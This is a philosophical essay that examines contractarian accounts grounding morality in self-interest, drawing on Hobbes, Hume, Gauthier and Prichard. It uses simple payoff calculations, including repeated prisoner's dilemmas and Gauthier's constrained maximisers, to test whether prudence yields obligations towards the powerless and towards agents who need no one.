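# Self-interest as a ground of moral obligation, and what it implies for those who cannot retaliate and those who need no one

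## The claim and the argument for it

An old account of morality grounds the duty to treat other people decently in self-interest. On this account, people owe one another honesty, fair dealing and freedom from violence because they need one another's help and have reason to fear one another's anger. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and, in the twentieth century, David Gauthier each defended a version of it. Awkwardly, the account seems to imply that a being that can neither help nor harm anyone has no claim on anybody, and that an agent strong enough to need nobody has no duties.

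A trader who sells grain in a market town gives full measure and does not pass off damp grain as dry. He has no particular affection for his customers, but he wants them back next week, and he knows that a customer who catches him cheating will tell her neighbours, go to the magistrate or send her brothers round. Fair dealing costs him a little on every sale and saves him a good deal more. According to the self-interest account, these facts about his position are why he has an obligation to deal fairly. Suppose, though, that a customer is travelling alone, will never pass through again, cannot tell damp grain from dry, and is unknown in the town. Those facts no longer hold, and a defender of the account must either find others to support the obligation or accept that the trader owes her nothing.

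Moehler's short book *Contractarianism*, which defends a view of this kind, starts from Plato's *Republic*, where the character Glaucon presents it as the common opinion. Glaucon suggests that most people are too weak to dominate everyone else and want to be safe. So they give up the benefits of exploiting others, on condition that others do the same, and they punish whoever breaks the arrangement. On this account, morality is second best, falling between doing wrong without being punished, which would be best, and suffering wrong with no means of redress, which would be worst.

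### The argument

The reasoning behind the claim has four premises and two conclusions.

1. An agent has reason to do only what serves its interests.
2. Treating the members of one's society decently serves one's interests, because one depends on them and they can retaliate.
3. Reasons of this kind can ground moral obligations.

So agents have moral obligations to the members of their society.

4. Where dependence and retaliation are both absent, no such reason exists.

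So nobody owes anything to the powerless outsider, and an agent that needs and fears no one owes nothing to anybody.

*Dependence* here is the loss an agent would suffer if another party stopped cooperating with it. An agent can find another party useful without depending on it in this sense, since many useful things can be taken by force. *Retaliation* is harm that a mistreated party, or someone acting for it, such as the angry brothers, can impose in return.

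Premise 1 is a thesis about reasons. It is closest to rational egoism, which makes self-interest the test of rational action, but it is easily confused with two other views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines psychological egoism as the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare, and ethical egoism as the claim that an action is morally right if and only if it maximizes the agent's self-interest. Since premise 1 is about reasons, cases of real self-sacrifice do not refute it; they would only show that people sometimes act without good reason. Nor does it make cheating morally right whenever cheating benefits the agent, because moral notions appear only at premise 3.

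The argument depends heavily on what "interests" means. In a narrow sense, an agent's interests are its own survival, safety, comfort and wealth. In a broad sense, they include whatever the agent cares about. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, uses a very broad sense. His egoist maximizes value as measured from the egoist's own standpoint, and he concedes that this definition includes people whose aims concern others. But he insists that reasons are relative to the agent. If a nuclear waste site in the Antarctic gives him better prospects of survival than one in Allegheny County, he has a reason to choose the Antarctic, but it does not follow that anyone else does. Some philosophers, including G. E. Moore and Thomas Nagel, reject this and hold that a reason for one person to prefer an outcome is a reason for everybody.

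The broad sense makes premise 1 easier to believe and premise 4 much harder. Someone who is fond of stray dogs has her own reason to feed them, though no stray will ever repay her or take revenge. The harsh conclusions depend on the narrow sense. The philosopher Eggers (2017) argues this in *Applied ethics* about Hobbes, Gauthier and the German philosopher Peter Stemmer. He thinks they exclude animals and severely disabled people because they set altruistic desires aside at the start, which the general idea of agreement for mutual benefit does not require. The four premises use "interests" in the narrow sense, which is the hardest test of the view.

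Premise 2 combines two considerations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* takes from the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson: people are vulnerable to attack by others, and they can all gain by cooperating. Either can be present without the other. A merchant has something to fear from a highwayman but nothing to gain, while a frail physician could help him but poses no threat. The balance between the two considerations affects what sort of morality results, since fear alone supports little more than an agreement to leave one another in peace, while the gains from cooperation can support arrangements for mutual help.

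Premise 3 turns good advice into a duty. Eggers reports that contractarians typically treat moral obligation as prudential, meaning that a person must act in a certain way because doing so is necessary to achieve their own goals. The obligation does not rest on a promise, real or imagined. Whether this amounts to an obligation at all is a serious question. H. A. Prichard objected in 1912 that showing people that doing their duty is in their interest can only make them want to do it.

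The first conclusion can hold even if the second fails. Suppose premise 1 were weaker, so that interests supplied some reasons and other things, such as another creature's pain, supplied more. The trader would still have his prudential reason to be fair, so the first conclusion would still hold, but the second would no longer follow. Getting from "there is no prudential reason to spare this being" to "nobody has a duty to spare it" requires the word "only" in premise 1 and an unstated assumption that nobody has a duty without a reason to carry it out. One can therefore consistently believe that self-interest grounds many duties among equals and that there are also duties it does not ground.

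### Reasons, duties and standing

A *prudential reason* is a reason to act that comes from the agent's own interests. A *moral obligation* is something an agent must do whether or not it wants to, and others can blame it for failing to do it. The trader's wish for repeat business is a prudential reason. If his fairness is also an obligation, he would deserve blame for cheating, whereas a trader who was merely foolish would deserve pity or advice.

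A *directed duty* is one that an agent owes to a particular being, and breaking it wrongs that being. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, counts morally in his own right. If she accepts and later hurts Rosko, she breaks a duty to each of them. If she had agreed only not to damage Bob's belongings, hurting Rosko would wrong Bob alone, much as scratching his cart would. A being has *moral standing* if others can owe duties directly to it. According to the handbook chapter *Animal Rights* (2025), many people believe that animals have this standing, that individual animals matter for their own sakes, and that humans can have duties to them.

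If the four premises of the prudential argument are true, a party's standing depends on how much power it has in relation to another. Most people who credit a dog with standing do so instead because of something about the dog itself, such as its ability to suffer. The decisive test is what Eggers calls the power condition: the rules protect a being in its own right only if it can do things that others want protection from or want to be able to count on. A villager meets this condition with her neighbours but may not meet it with an emperor. If she does not, her neighbours would owe her fair treatment and the emperor would not, though nothing about her differs between the two cases.

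Some contractarians dispute this bleak reading. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that contractarianism can give many animals enough moral standing to require decent treatment, while allowing that some beings have more standing than others. If he is right, even people who accept the other premises should think premise 4 is too strong.

### Four separate questions

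Arguments about morality and self-interest often go wrong because the participants are answering different questions: why moral rules arose, what justifies them, what motivates people to keep them, or whom they protect.

An account of how a rule arose can be true without justifying the rule. Suppose that honest weights became the rule in the grain market because traders wanted repeat customers. That history leaves open whether anyone now has good reason to keep the rule. The difference between explaining and justifying is clearest in the work of Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Pateman traces the subordination of women to an implicit contract among men, and Mills traces white supremacy to one among whites. Both use the contract to explain an arrangement they condemn.

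In the contractarian tradition, as Eggers sets it out, a rule is justified if rational, self-interested individuals would agree to it because they gain more when people generally follow it than when there is no such rule. The agreement is hypothetical, so a rule can be justified even if no one ever actually agreed to it.

What motivates people to follow a rule is separate from what justifies it. On Moehler's reading, Hume thought that people who live under useful conventions for long enough come to value them for their own sake. A trader who grew up in an honest town may never calculate whether honesty benefits him, and would be ashamed to. His shame explains why he gives customers full measure, but it does not replace the justification for the rule. It is just as common for someone to see the point of a rule but have no inclination to follow it when nobody is watching.

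Eggers distinguishes the people the rules protect from the people who could have agreed to them. A small child is not a party to any bargain, but the parties may care about children and write protections for them into the rules. The four premises concern justification and protection, so evidence about how morality evolved, or about what people feel when they keep a promise, bears on them only indirectly.

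### Contractarianism and contractualism

Two families of theory with similar names make agreement the test of moral rules. *Contractarianism* is the view that morality consists of rules that self-interested agents would accept for mutual advantage, knowing who they are and how strong they are. *Contractualism* is the view that morality consists of rules that people could justify to one another under conditions that build in impartiality or respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces contractarianism to Hobbes, with Gauthier and Narveson as modern examples, and contractualism to Immanuel Kant, with John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as modern examples. Moehler rightly complains that writers have used the labels inconsistently. He also puts Hume under a third label, conventionalism, because Hume thinks people have some natural benevolence and appeals to conventions that actually develop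 among them.

The practical difference between Rawls and Gauthier lies in what the parties know. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows his own identity or abilities. Gauthier contrasts this with his own approach, in which each person is fully aware of his or her circumstances, capacities and concerns. Behind the veil, the grain trader cannot tell whether he will turn out to be the trader or the lone traveller, so he has good reason to want a rule that protects the traveller. If he knows he is the trader, that reason disappears. Rawls described the result of unconstrained bargaining as "to each according to his threat advantage".

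Premise 4 therefore hardly applies to contractualism, which can protect the traveller however weak she is. But this protection depends on a moral assumption. On Moehler's account of Rawls, reasonable people want to justify themselves to others because they respect them as free and equal, whatever threat those others pose. A trader who feels no such respect can ask why he should reason from behind the veil of ignorance at all.

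The main attraction of the self-interest view is that it offers a reason to be moral even to someone who does not care about others. An appeal to compassion gives such a person no reason to act, because he has no compassion. Margaret Moore, writing about Gauthier's project, calls self-interest an unproblematic motive and points out that if moral rules further our interests, it is not hard to explain why we would obey them. The view also relies on fewer philosophical assumptions than its old rival. Socrates answers Glaucon that goodness is a kind of mental health and that whoever knows the good will love it. Moehler judges that this answer depends on assumptions about reality and knowledge that are hard to prove.

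Moehler adds an argument from moral disagreement. Members of a society who hold clashing moral views, or none, may still all want to live in peace, and rules that serve that aim can appeal to all of them. He argues that, under certain conditions, this is the only defensible approach that can secure lasting and mutually beneficial cooperation. He holds that no group should impose its morality on the rest because imposed rules would be unstable among agents of roughly equal natural power. That reason weakens or disappears when one side is far stronger.

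Even among equals, Gauthier answers the sceptic only in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anita Superson observes that he replies to the person who asks "why should I be moral?" but not to others, such as the person who will act morally but sees no need to have moral motives. The trader is rather like this second person, because he gives full measure for a reason his customers might wish were different.

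### Three kinds of non-member

A *non-member* is a being outside the cooperating group, and there are three quite different ways of being outside.

Cattle, newborn infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities cannot agree to keep terms in return for others keeping theirs. They are the standard counterexamples to contractarianism, and Gauthier and Stemmer largely accept that a morality of mutual advantage does not cover them.

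Others, such as enslaved people, could take part, but the group shuts them out. Contractarians can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that excluding them is irrational because they can both benefit and return benefits. But a ruling group that gains more from forced labour than it would from trade, and can put down any revolt, has no prudential reason to include them. These people are weak largely because of what the group has done to them, so Premise 4 has the especially ugly implication that a group could cancel its duties to people by disarming them.

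The remaining kind of non-member has no need to take part. Glaucon's illustration is the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. He says nobody with such a ring would have the strength of will to stay honest; the wearer would take what he liked from the market stalls and kill whom he pleased, "like a god among men". The ring removes the fear of punishment and a bad reputation, but the wearer still depends on others, since the stalls are full only because other people go on growing, carrying and selling things. He needs their cooperation but has no prudential reason to be honest, because he won't lose it over thefts that nobody can trace to him. So dependence restrains an agent only when mistreating others puts their cooperation at risk. An agent that needs no one is a more extreme case than Gyges, because it would be no worse off if it lost the whole market.

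## Why it pays to treat equals well

Premise 2 is strongest among people who need one another, and can hurt one another, about equally. Hobbes thought that people are naturally in this position. In the *Leviathan* (1651) chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he grants that some people are stronger or quicker-witted than others but denies that the differences matter much. The weakest man "has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Even a champion wrestler can be attacked in his sleep or poisoned. Hobbes also thinks that prudence is only experience, which everyone acquires at the same rate. He jokes that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign that a thing is equally distributed.

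So Hobbes does not need people to be equally talented. He needs only that any of them could kill any other.

Hobbes argues that this equality first leads to war. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so two people who want the same field become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, and the safest course is to attack first. A neighbour's power to hurt me is therefore both a reason to leave him alone and a reason to get rid of him before he uses it. Which reason is stronger depends on whether people can trust a peace to hold, and Hobbes thought they could not without a government. Two chapters later, in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he calls for a power that makes people keep their agreements by "the terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them.

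In the same chapter, Hobbes argues that people should be treated as equals even if they are not. If nature has made people equal, he reasons, they should acknowledge it. If nature has made them unequal, people who *think* themselves equal will still refuse to make peace except on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace must grant the equality anyway. This argument only works if their refusal can harm the other side, so it gives no reason to grant equality to people who have no weapons or allies.

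In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argues that human beings need society because they want a great deal and can get hardly any of it alone. A lion also has a large appetite, but it is strong enough to satisfy it. Sheep and oxen are weak, but they want little and find it easily. Society lets people meet their needs because they can join forces to do heavier work, get better at their trades by specialising, and protect one another against bad luck.

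According to Hume, society is threatened because possessions are easy to take. Nobody can steal another person's peace of mind, and a robber who injures someone's body gains no strength from it. But stolen grain is as useful to the thief as it was to the owner, and there is never enough for everyone. Hume thinks nearly everyone's kind feelings, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones, and he points to fathers who spend most of their money on their families. This kindness does little for strangers, though, because a man who steals for his children harms his neighbours as much as one who steals for himself.

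Hume's remedy is a convention, by which he means a shared sense of common interest. Each person leaves the others' goods alone, provided they do the same. This requires no promise, just as two men rowing a boat keep time without one because neither would get far if the other stopped. Conventions about property develop slowly, as languages and money do, while people learn what happens when they break them. Hume thinks benevolence towards strangers is too weak to restrain greed, and that only greed itself can do so, once people notice that they get more from a peaceful market than from everyone grabbing what they can.

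The convention is useful only under certain conditions, which philosophers call the circumstances of justice. Hume, in *Of Justice*, from his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), identifies them by imagining cases where they are absent. Property would be pointless if nature supplied everything without limit, as it does air, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. At the other extreme, people who survive a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, and a decent man who falls among ruffians may arm himself with the nearest sword, whoever owns it. Rules of justice are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but not desperately so and people are generous within limits. Hume adds that the parties must be roughly equal in strength, a condition that later creates serious problems for the account. He also holds that where the rules are useless,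 the obligation to follow them lapses.

### The restraint condition

Hobbes's argument relies mainly on retaliation and Hume's mainly on dependence. A simple inequality, the *restraint condition*, keeps the two apart. Mistreating someone pays only if

g > D + qH

Here g is how much more the agent gains by the mistreatment than by dealing fairly. D is the value of the cooperation the agent loses as a result, q is the chance that someone retaliates, and H is the harm the retaliation would do.

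Suppose the grain trader can make an extra 10 coins by selling a load of damp grain to a regular customer. He would lose her future business, worth 8 coins to him, and there is a 0.3 chance that she would go to the magistrate or send her brothers after him, which would cost him 20. The right-hand side is 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 14, so he would gain 10 coins by cheating her but expect to lose 14. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

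| Change | g | D + qH | Result of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | He loses 4 |
| The gain rises to 15 | 15 | 14 | He gains 1 |
| Her future custom is worth nothing | 10 | 6 | He gains 4 |
| There is no chance of retaliation | 10 | 8 | He gains 2 |
| Retaliation would cost only 5 | 10 | 9.5 | He gains 0.5 |

Her custom is worth 8 to the trader and the threat of her brothers is worth 6. Each is less than the 10 he could make by cheating, so he is honest only because he faces both. The chance of retaliation could fall from 0.3 to just above 0.1 and cheating would still be unprofitable. But if she moved away and bought her grain elsewhere, the threat of her brothers would not be enough to keep him honest.

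This simplifies matters in at least two ways. It treats every coin as equally important, although a trader close to ruin would fear a loss of 20 coins more than twice as much as a loss of 10. It also leaves out the advantage of striking first. If the trader could have the brothers jailed on a false charge, that mistreatment would remove the threat meant to restrain him. In Hobbes's state of nature, this advantage can be large enough to reverse the result.

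### When the parties meet again

The figure of 8 for D represents all future trade. Game theorists use the *repeated prisoner's dilemma* to study how the prospect of future dealings restrains people. In each round, two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

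In a single round, a self-interested player defects, because defecting brings 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players reason this way, so each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

Repetition can change this. Let w be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be another round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and after that defects for ever. Someone who always cooperates with such a partner gets 3 in every round, which is worth

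3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

Someone who defects at once gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + w/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both are worth 6. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9.

The restraint condition gives the same result. Defecting gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately but loses 2 from cooperation in every later round, a loss worth 2w/(1 − w). Lost cooperation is the only penalty, so qH is zero. The gain exceeds the loss when w is below 0.5. Dependence alone can therefore keep two people cooperating, provided they expect to go on meeting.

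Punishing for ever is harsh, and a player might prefer tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but players must be more patient for it to sustain cooperation. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and then 3 that steady cooperation would have brought. After that, both players cooperate again. So cooperation holds only if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, which means w must be at least two-thirds.

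These results show only that cooperation is possible among self-interested people. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting in every round is also the best reply. Cooperation also requires that the players can see what the other has done and that they don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both will defect in that round, because neither has anything to lose by it. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Similarly, a trader who announces that he is retiring at the end of the month has less to lose by cheating, so his customers have good reason to inspect the grain.

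### The undetected cheat

The calculation for the trader assumed that his customer would find out. If she doesn't, he keeps her custom and her brothers don't retaliate. Let d be the chance that she discovers the fraud. His expected loss from cheating then falls from 14 to 14d, so he gains by cheating whenever 10 > 14d, which means whenever d is below about 0.71. Even on figures that seemed to favour honesty comfortably, the trader should cheat if he has a 30 per cent chance of getting away with it.

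The ring of Gyges reduces d to zero. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. The shepherd takes a gold ring from a corpse and discovers that he becomes invisible when he turns its setting inwards. He arranges to join the messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

Glaucon's prediction that nobody with such a ring would stay honest may well be too gloomy, since some people would surely not steal from the market stalls. But premise 2 has a problem however many people would stay honest. With no chance of discovery, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so any gain is a sufficient prudential reason to steal.

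Glaucon then shows that the magic is unnecessary. He imagines an unjust man skilful enough to have a perfect reputation for justice, who wins public office, marries into any family he likes and makes money in every partnership. He contrasts this man with a just one whom everyone believes to be a villain and who ends up on the rack. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus complains that fathers who tell their sons to be just are actually recommending the good name that justice brings. If the benefits come from the good name, a self-interested son should get it with as little sacrifice as he can.

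In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes gives the same challenge to a character he calls the Foole, who admits that people make agreements and that breaking them is called injustice. But he asks whether injustice might still be reasonable sometimes, especially when a man gains so much from it that he can ignore both the reproaches and the power of others. His favourite example is a man who gains a kingdom by treachery.

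Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power exists to enforce the agreement. He argues first that an act should be judged by what the agent could have foreseen, so a reckless act does not become reasonable because it happens to turn out well. He then argues that nobody can hope to survive without allies, and allies will not knowingly keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. Such a man can remain in society only through other people's mistakes, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on those. Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, others will learn from it to do the same to the new king.

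This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his principles, or who breaks promises so often that everyone can work them out, but a much weaker one to a Foole who hides his principles and breaks promises only when he is unlikely to be caught. Hobbes writes as if a man who breaks an agreement declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but nobody learns this from a secret breach. Suppose that exile would cost the trader 200 coins and that a particular fraud would bring him 10. The fraud still pays if the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. A defender of Hobbes could reply that no profit is worth any risk to one's life, but fishermen and many others regularly take small risks to their lives for money, and nobody thinks they are irrational.

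Hume's *sensible knave* is this quieter Foole. He appears in the "Conclusion" of the *Enquiry*, just after Hume has argued that nearly every virtue serves the interests of the person who has it. Justice is the awkward exception. The knave agrees that society would collapse without property and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he thinks the wisest person follows the general rule and takes advantage of the exceptions, since one small fraud will not bring down the market.

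Hume himself had already made the points on which the knave relies. He says in the *Treatise* that a single just act, such as returning a fortune to a miser, may harm the public, and that a man may ruin himself by a single act of integrity. He thinks the whole scheme of justice is still enormously beneficial to everyone, and "'Tis impossible to separate the good from the ill." This is plausible for society as a whole, since a market in which everyone cheated when it suited them would soon have no customers. But the knave is choosing only for himself, and as long as most people are not like him, he can have both the benefits of the scheme and the profits of his fraud.

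Hume admits that it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that satisfies someone who thinks one is needed, but he offers two. The first is a prudential warning that knaves plan to cheat in moderation, then meet a temptation too good to resist and lose their reputation for ever. The second is that honest people value peace of mind and a clear view of their own conduct, which the successful knave has given up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The first answer is a fair warning to weak-willed knaves, but a sufficiently disciplined knave escapes it. The second gives honest people a good reason to stay honest, but it gives no reason to a knave who is untroubled by his conduct.

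### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, takes up the Foole's problem of why it is rational for people to keep fair terms when breaking them would benefit them more, even if it was rational to agree to them. According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Hobbes gave the Foole a political answer, a sovereign with the power to punish, while Gauthier wants a moral answer, in which people hold themselves to the terms.

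Gauthier sets himself a hard version of the task. Moore notes that his agents are "non-tuist", meaning they take no interest in the interests of the people they deal with. They also begin without any moral rules. According to Svejda (2010), in *Irrelevance and Evaluation*, Gauthier treats a perfectly competitive market as a "morally free zone", where they would need no such rules because everybody benefits when each person pursues their own interests. In real markets, goods can have hidden defects, such as damp grain that looks dry, so traders need some restraint.

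Gauthier distinguishes two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever best serves her own interests at the moment of choice. A *constrained maximiser* does her part in fair and mutually beneficial arrangements when she expects the others to do theirs, even if she could gain more by cheating them. She does not cooperate with people she expects to cheat her, and she behaves well because she has calculated that this kind of person does better in life.

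She needs some standard of what is fair, and Gauthier calls his *minimax relative concession*. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get from the arrangement without leaving the others worse off than if there were no deal. Its concession is what it then gives up, as a fraction of what it stood to gain. The fair bargain makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose a trader could gain at most 60 coins from a partnership and a carter at most 30, and that every coin the carter gets costs the trader two. The fair bargain gives them 30 and 15, so that each gives up half. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the two positions are identical, fairness means that both cooperate.

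The argument is easiest to make if people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes two arguments that Gauthier considers about such people. The first is that one does better by defecting whatever other people do, so it must be better to be a straightforward maximiser, someone disposed to defect. Gauthier rejects this because it treats other people's behaviour as fixed. If they can see that I am a cheat, they will not cooperate with me, so I never get the chance to exploit them. He accepts the second argument, that constrained maximisers do better because they cooperate with one another, while straightforward maximisers get only what is available without cooperation.

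But people are not transparent, and if they were completely opaque, cheats would do better because nobody could avoid them. Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes. Whether constrained maximising is in a person's interest then depends on how often those judgments are right.

He works this out for a prisoner's dilemma in which a person gets 1 for cheating someone who cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q now be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser fails to recognise her and is cheated. (In the restraint condition, q was the chance of retaliation.) Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

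Everyone can expect at least 1/3 by default, so it is enough to count the gains and losses from there. A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 when she meets another and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser takes her in, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 whenever she meets a constrained maximiser and fools her, which happens with probability rq. Her expected payoff is

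1/3 + 2rq/3

Constrained maximising is better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Moving the terms in q to the right gives rp > (1 + r)q, and so

p/q > (r + 1)/r

If half the population are constrained maximisers, r is 1/2 and the ratio p/q must exceed 3 for them to do better than cheats. Two constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a cheat is to deceive one of them. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the constrained maximiser expects a payoff of about 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the cheat. If q rises to 0.3, the ratio falls to about 2.7, and the cheat expects about 0.43, compared with 0.42 for the constrained maximiser.

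The condition gets harder to meet as cooperators become rarer. If nine people in ten are constrained maximisers, the ratio has to exceed only about 2.1, but if only one in ten is, it has to exceed 11. The threshold never falls below 2. Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a reason to stay trustworthy in a society that is already fairly trustworthy, but very little reason to the first honest trader in a mostly dishonest market, who will find hardly any other cooperators to recognise.

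The averages also hide differences between people. Suppose again that p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and half the population cooperates, but that one straightforward maximiser is an unusually good liar who fools a fraction s of the cooperators she meets. Her expected payoff is 1/3 + s/3, which is higher than a constrained maximiser's 0.43 whenever s is above 0.3. Gauthier therefore has a reply to the average knave, but not to one who lies this well. Cooperators have a reason to become better judges of character, but cheats have just as strong a reason to become better liars.

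### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the condition is met, and it is rational to be a constrained maximiser. A carter has hauled the trader's grain to the next town because the trader promised to pay him and is the sort of man who pays. The carter is emigrating tomorrow, and nobody else knows about the arrangement. The trader has profited from being disposed to pay, but why is it rational for him to pay now?

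Gauthier's original answer was that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. Derek Parfit argued that this does not follow, because it can be rational to make oneself behave irrationally. In one of his examples, one of two men on a desert island turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He then threatens to blow them both up unless the other man does what he wants. The disposition benefits him greatly as long as the other man gives in, but one day the other man refuses. If Gauthier's principle is right, it is now rational for him to set off the bomb, which is absurd.

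In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier defends the principle by arguing, as Uzan-Milofsky sets it out, that a fully rational person can examine her own standard for making decisions and replace it with a better one. So a constrained maximiser who keeps her word has changed her view of what counts as a good reason, and is not suffering from a useful madness. This makes her psychology easier to understand, but it doesn't resolve the bomb case, because the man who makes threats could describe himself in the same way.

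Gauthier later narrowed the principle so that it still covered promises but excluded failed threats. Under the narrower test, it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. The trader passes this test because, in the payoffs above, paying the carter leaves him with 2/3, and he would have had 1/3 without the arrangement. The man with the bomb fails it because he would be better off if he had never made the threat.

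The narrower test gives sensible results in both cases and matches what most people think about promises and threats. But a self-interested agent may not have to accept it. The trader already has the money, and he can either pay the carter and keep 2/3 or refuse and keep 1. Gauthier asks him to compare 2/3 with the 1/3 he would have had without the deal, but 1/3 is no longer an option. The comparison will seem obviously relevant to someone who judges plans as a whole and sentimental to someone who judges each act separately, and it is hard to see how to settle their disagreement without assuming one side's view of rationality. The test also has the unwelcome consequence that if the grain loses so much value on the road that the trader would have been better off without the deal, he no longer has this reason to pay the carter.

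Uzan-Milofsky thinks the difficulty goes deeper, because most people will follow self-interest when it conflicts with mutual advantage, and Gauthier's "full rationality" avoids this result only by building impartiality into the definition of reason. If so, his argument assumes the morality it was supposed to produce. She also reports that in the 1990s he came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an *assurance game* and not from the prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each person prefers to cooperate if the other does too, so the only obstacle is a lack of trust. Many real dealings are probably like this, but the knave's are not, because he is defined as someone who prefers to cheat when others are honest. By 2013, Gauthier had given up constrained maximisation as the right account of rational cooperation.

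Even if it were always rational to keep one's actual promises, Gauthier's argument would have a further gap, because his moral rules come from a bargain that nobody ever struck. A farmer might gladly have bought hail insurance in the spring if anyone had offered it. If nobody did, and the summer passed without hail, he has no reason to pay a premium in the autumn just because he would have bought a policy. Gauthier later replied that following the rules people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That ideal is attractive, but a purely self-interested agent need not care about it.

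A defender of the self-interest account does not need the imaginary bargain. The trader needs others to be willing to deal with him, so he has a prudential reason to meet whatever standards his actual customers and carters insist on. This account is less ambitious than Gauthier's theory but more secure, because it rests on the same ordinary facts about repeat business and reputation as the restraint condition. But the standards then depend on who can insist on them. Gauthier's proviso against bettering oneself by making others worse off was meant to keep coercion out of the bargain, and the simpler account has no equivalent. A carter with plenty of other work can demand fair pay, but one with no other work and no brothers will have to take what the trader offers.

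## Whether a prudential reason can ground a moral obligation

The carter with no other work and no brothers gets whatever the trader chooses to pay him, because the trader loses nothing by underpaying him. Suppose instead that customers always discovered fraud, every carter had brothers, and people always did better by treating others decently. Premise 2 would then hold without exception, and the sensible knave would have no opportunities. But it would still be unclear whether people *owed* one another decent treatment or were simply wise to provide it. Premise 3, that reasons of self-interest can ground moral obligations, implies that they would owe it.

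### Wanting to pay and having to pay

Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) starts from a person who finds his duties irksome, wonders whether he might as well just have a good time, and asks for proof that he really ought to do what he has always believed he ought to do. Prichard thinks many philosophers, including Plato, have tried to supply this proof by arguing that doing one's duty makes one happy. He replies that this argument "fails to convince us that we ought to keep our engagements" and, if it works at all, "only makes us want to keep them".

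He compares the case with taking medicine. A reluctant patient becomes willing to take it when he learns that it will cure him, and that is all he wanted from an answer. Suppose the trader asks why he should pay the carter, and a friend shows him that he will gain by it in the long run. Like the patient, he becomes willing, but his friend hasn't answered his question, which was whether he owed the money.

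Prichard's objection has two premises. The first is that to show that someone ought to do something, one must point to a fact that makes the act obligatory. The second, which is the controversial one, is that benefiting the agent makes an act attractive to him but not obligatory. Prichard supports it by claiming that an "ought" can only follow from another "ought". Hurka (2010) explains in *Underivative Duty* that Prichard did not think prudential advice contains a real "ought". On his view, "You ought to take an umbrella" means only that you will get wet if you don't, and no duty follows from that.

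Hurka supplies an answer to this for the follower of Hobbes, who can propose a single supreme moral principle, that everyone ought to do whatever best satisfies their own desires. The duty to keep a promise then follows whenever keeping it best satisfies the promiser's desires, and the "ought" in the conclusion comes from an "ought" in the premises. So Prichard's rule about "ought" does not refute the Hobbesian, but to satisfy it he has to present self-interest as one moral principle among others, which people can judge by its results. Hurka tests the principle with a man who wants above all to be rich, and whose surest way of getting rich is to kill his cousin and inherit her money. According to the principle, he ought to kill her. Most people will be much more confident that he ought not to kill her than that everyone ought to satisfy their own desires.

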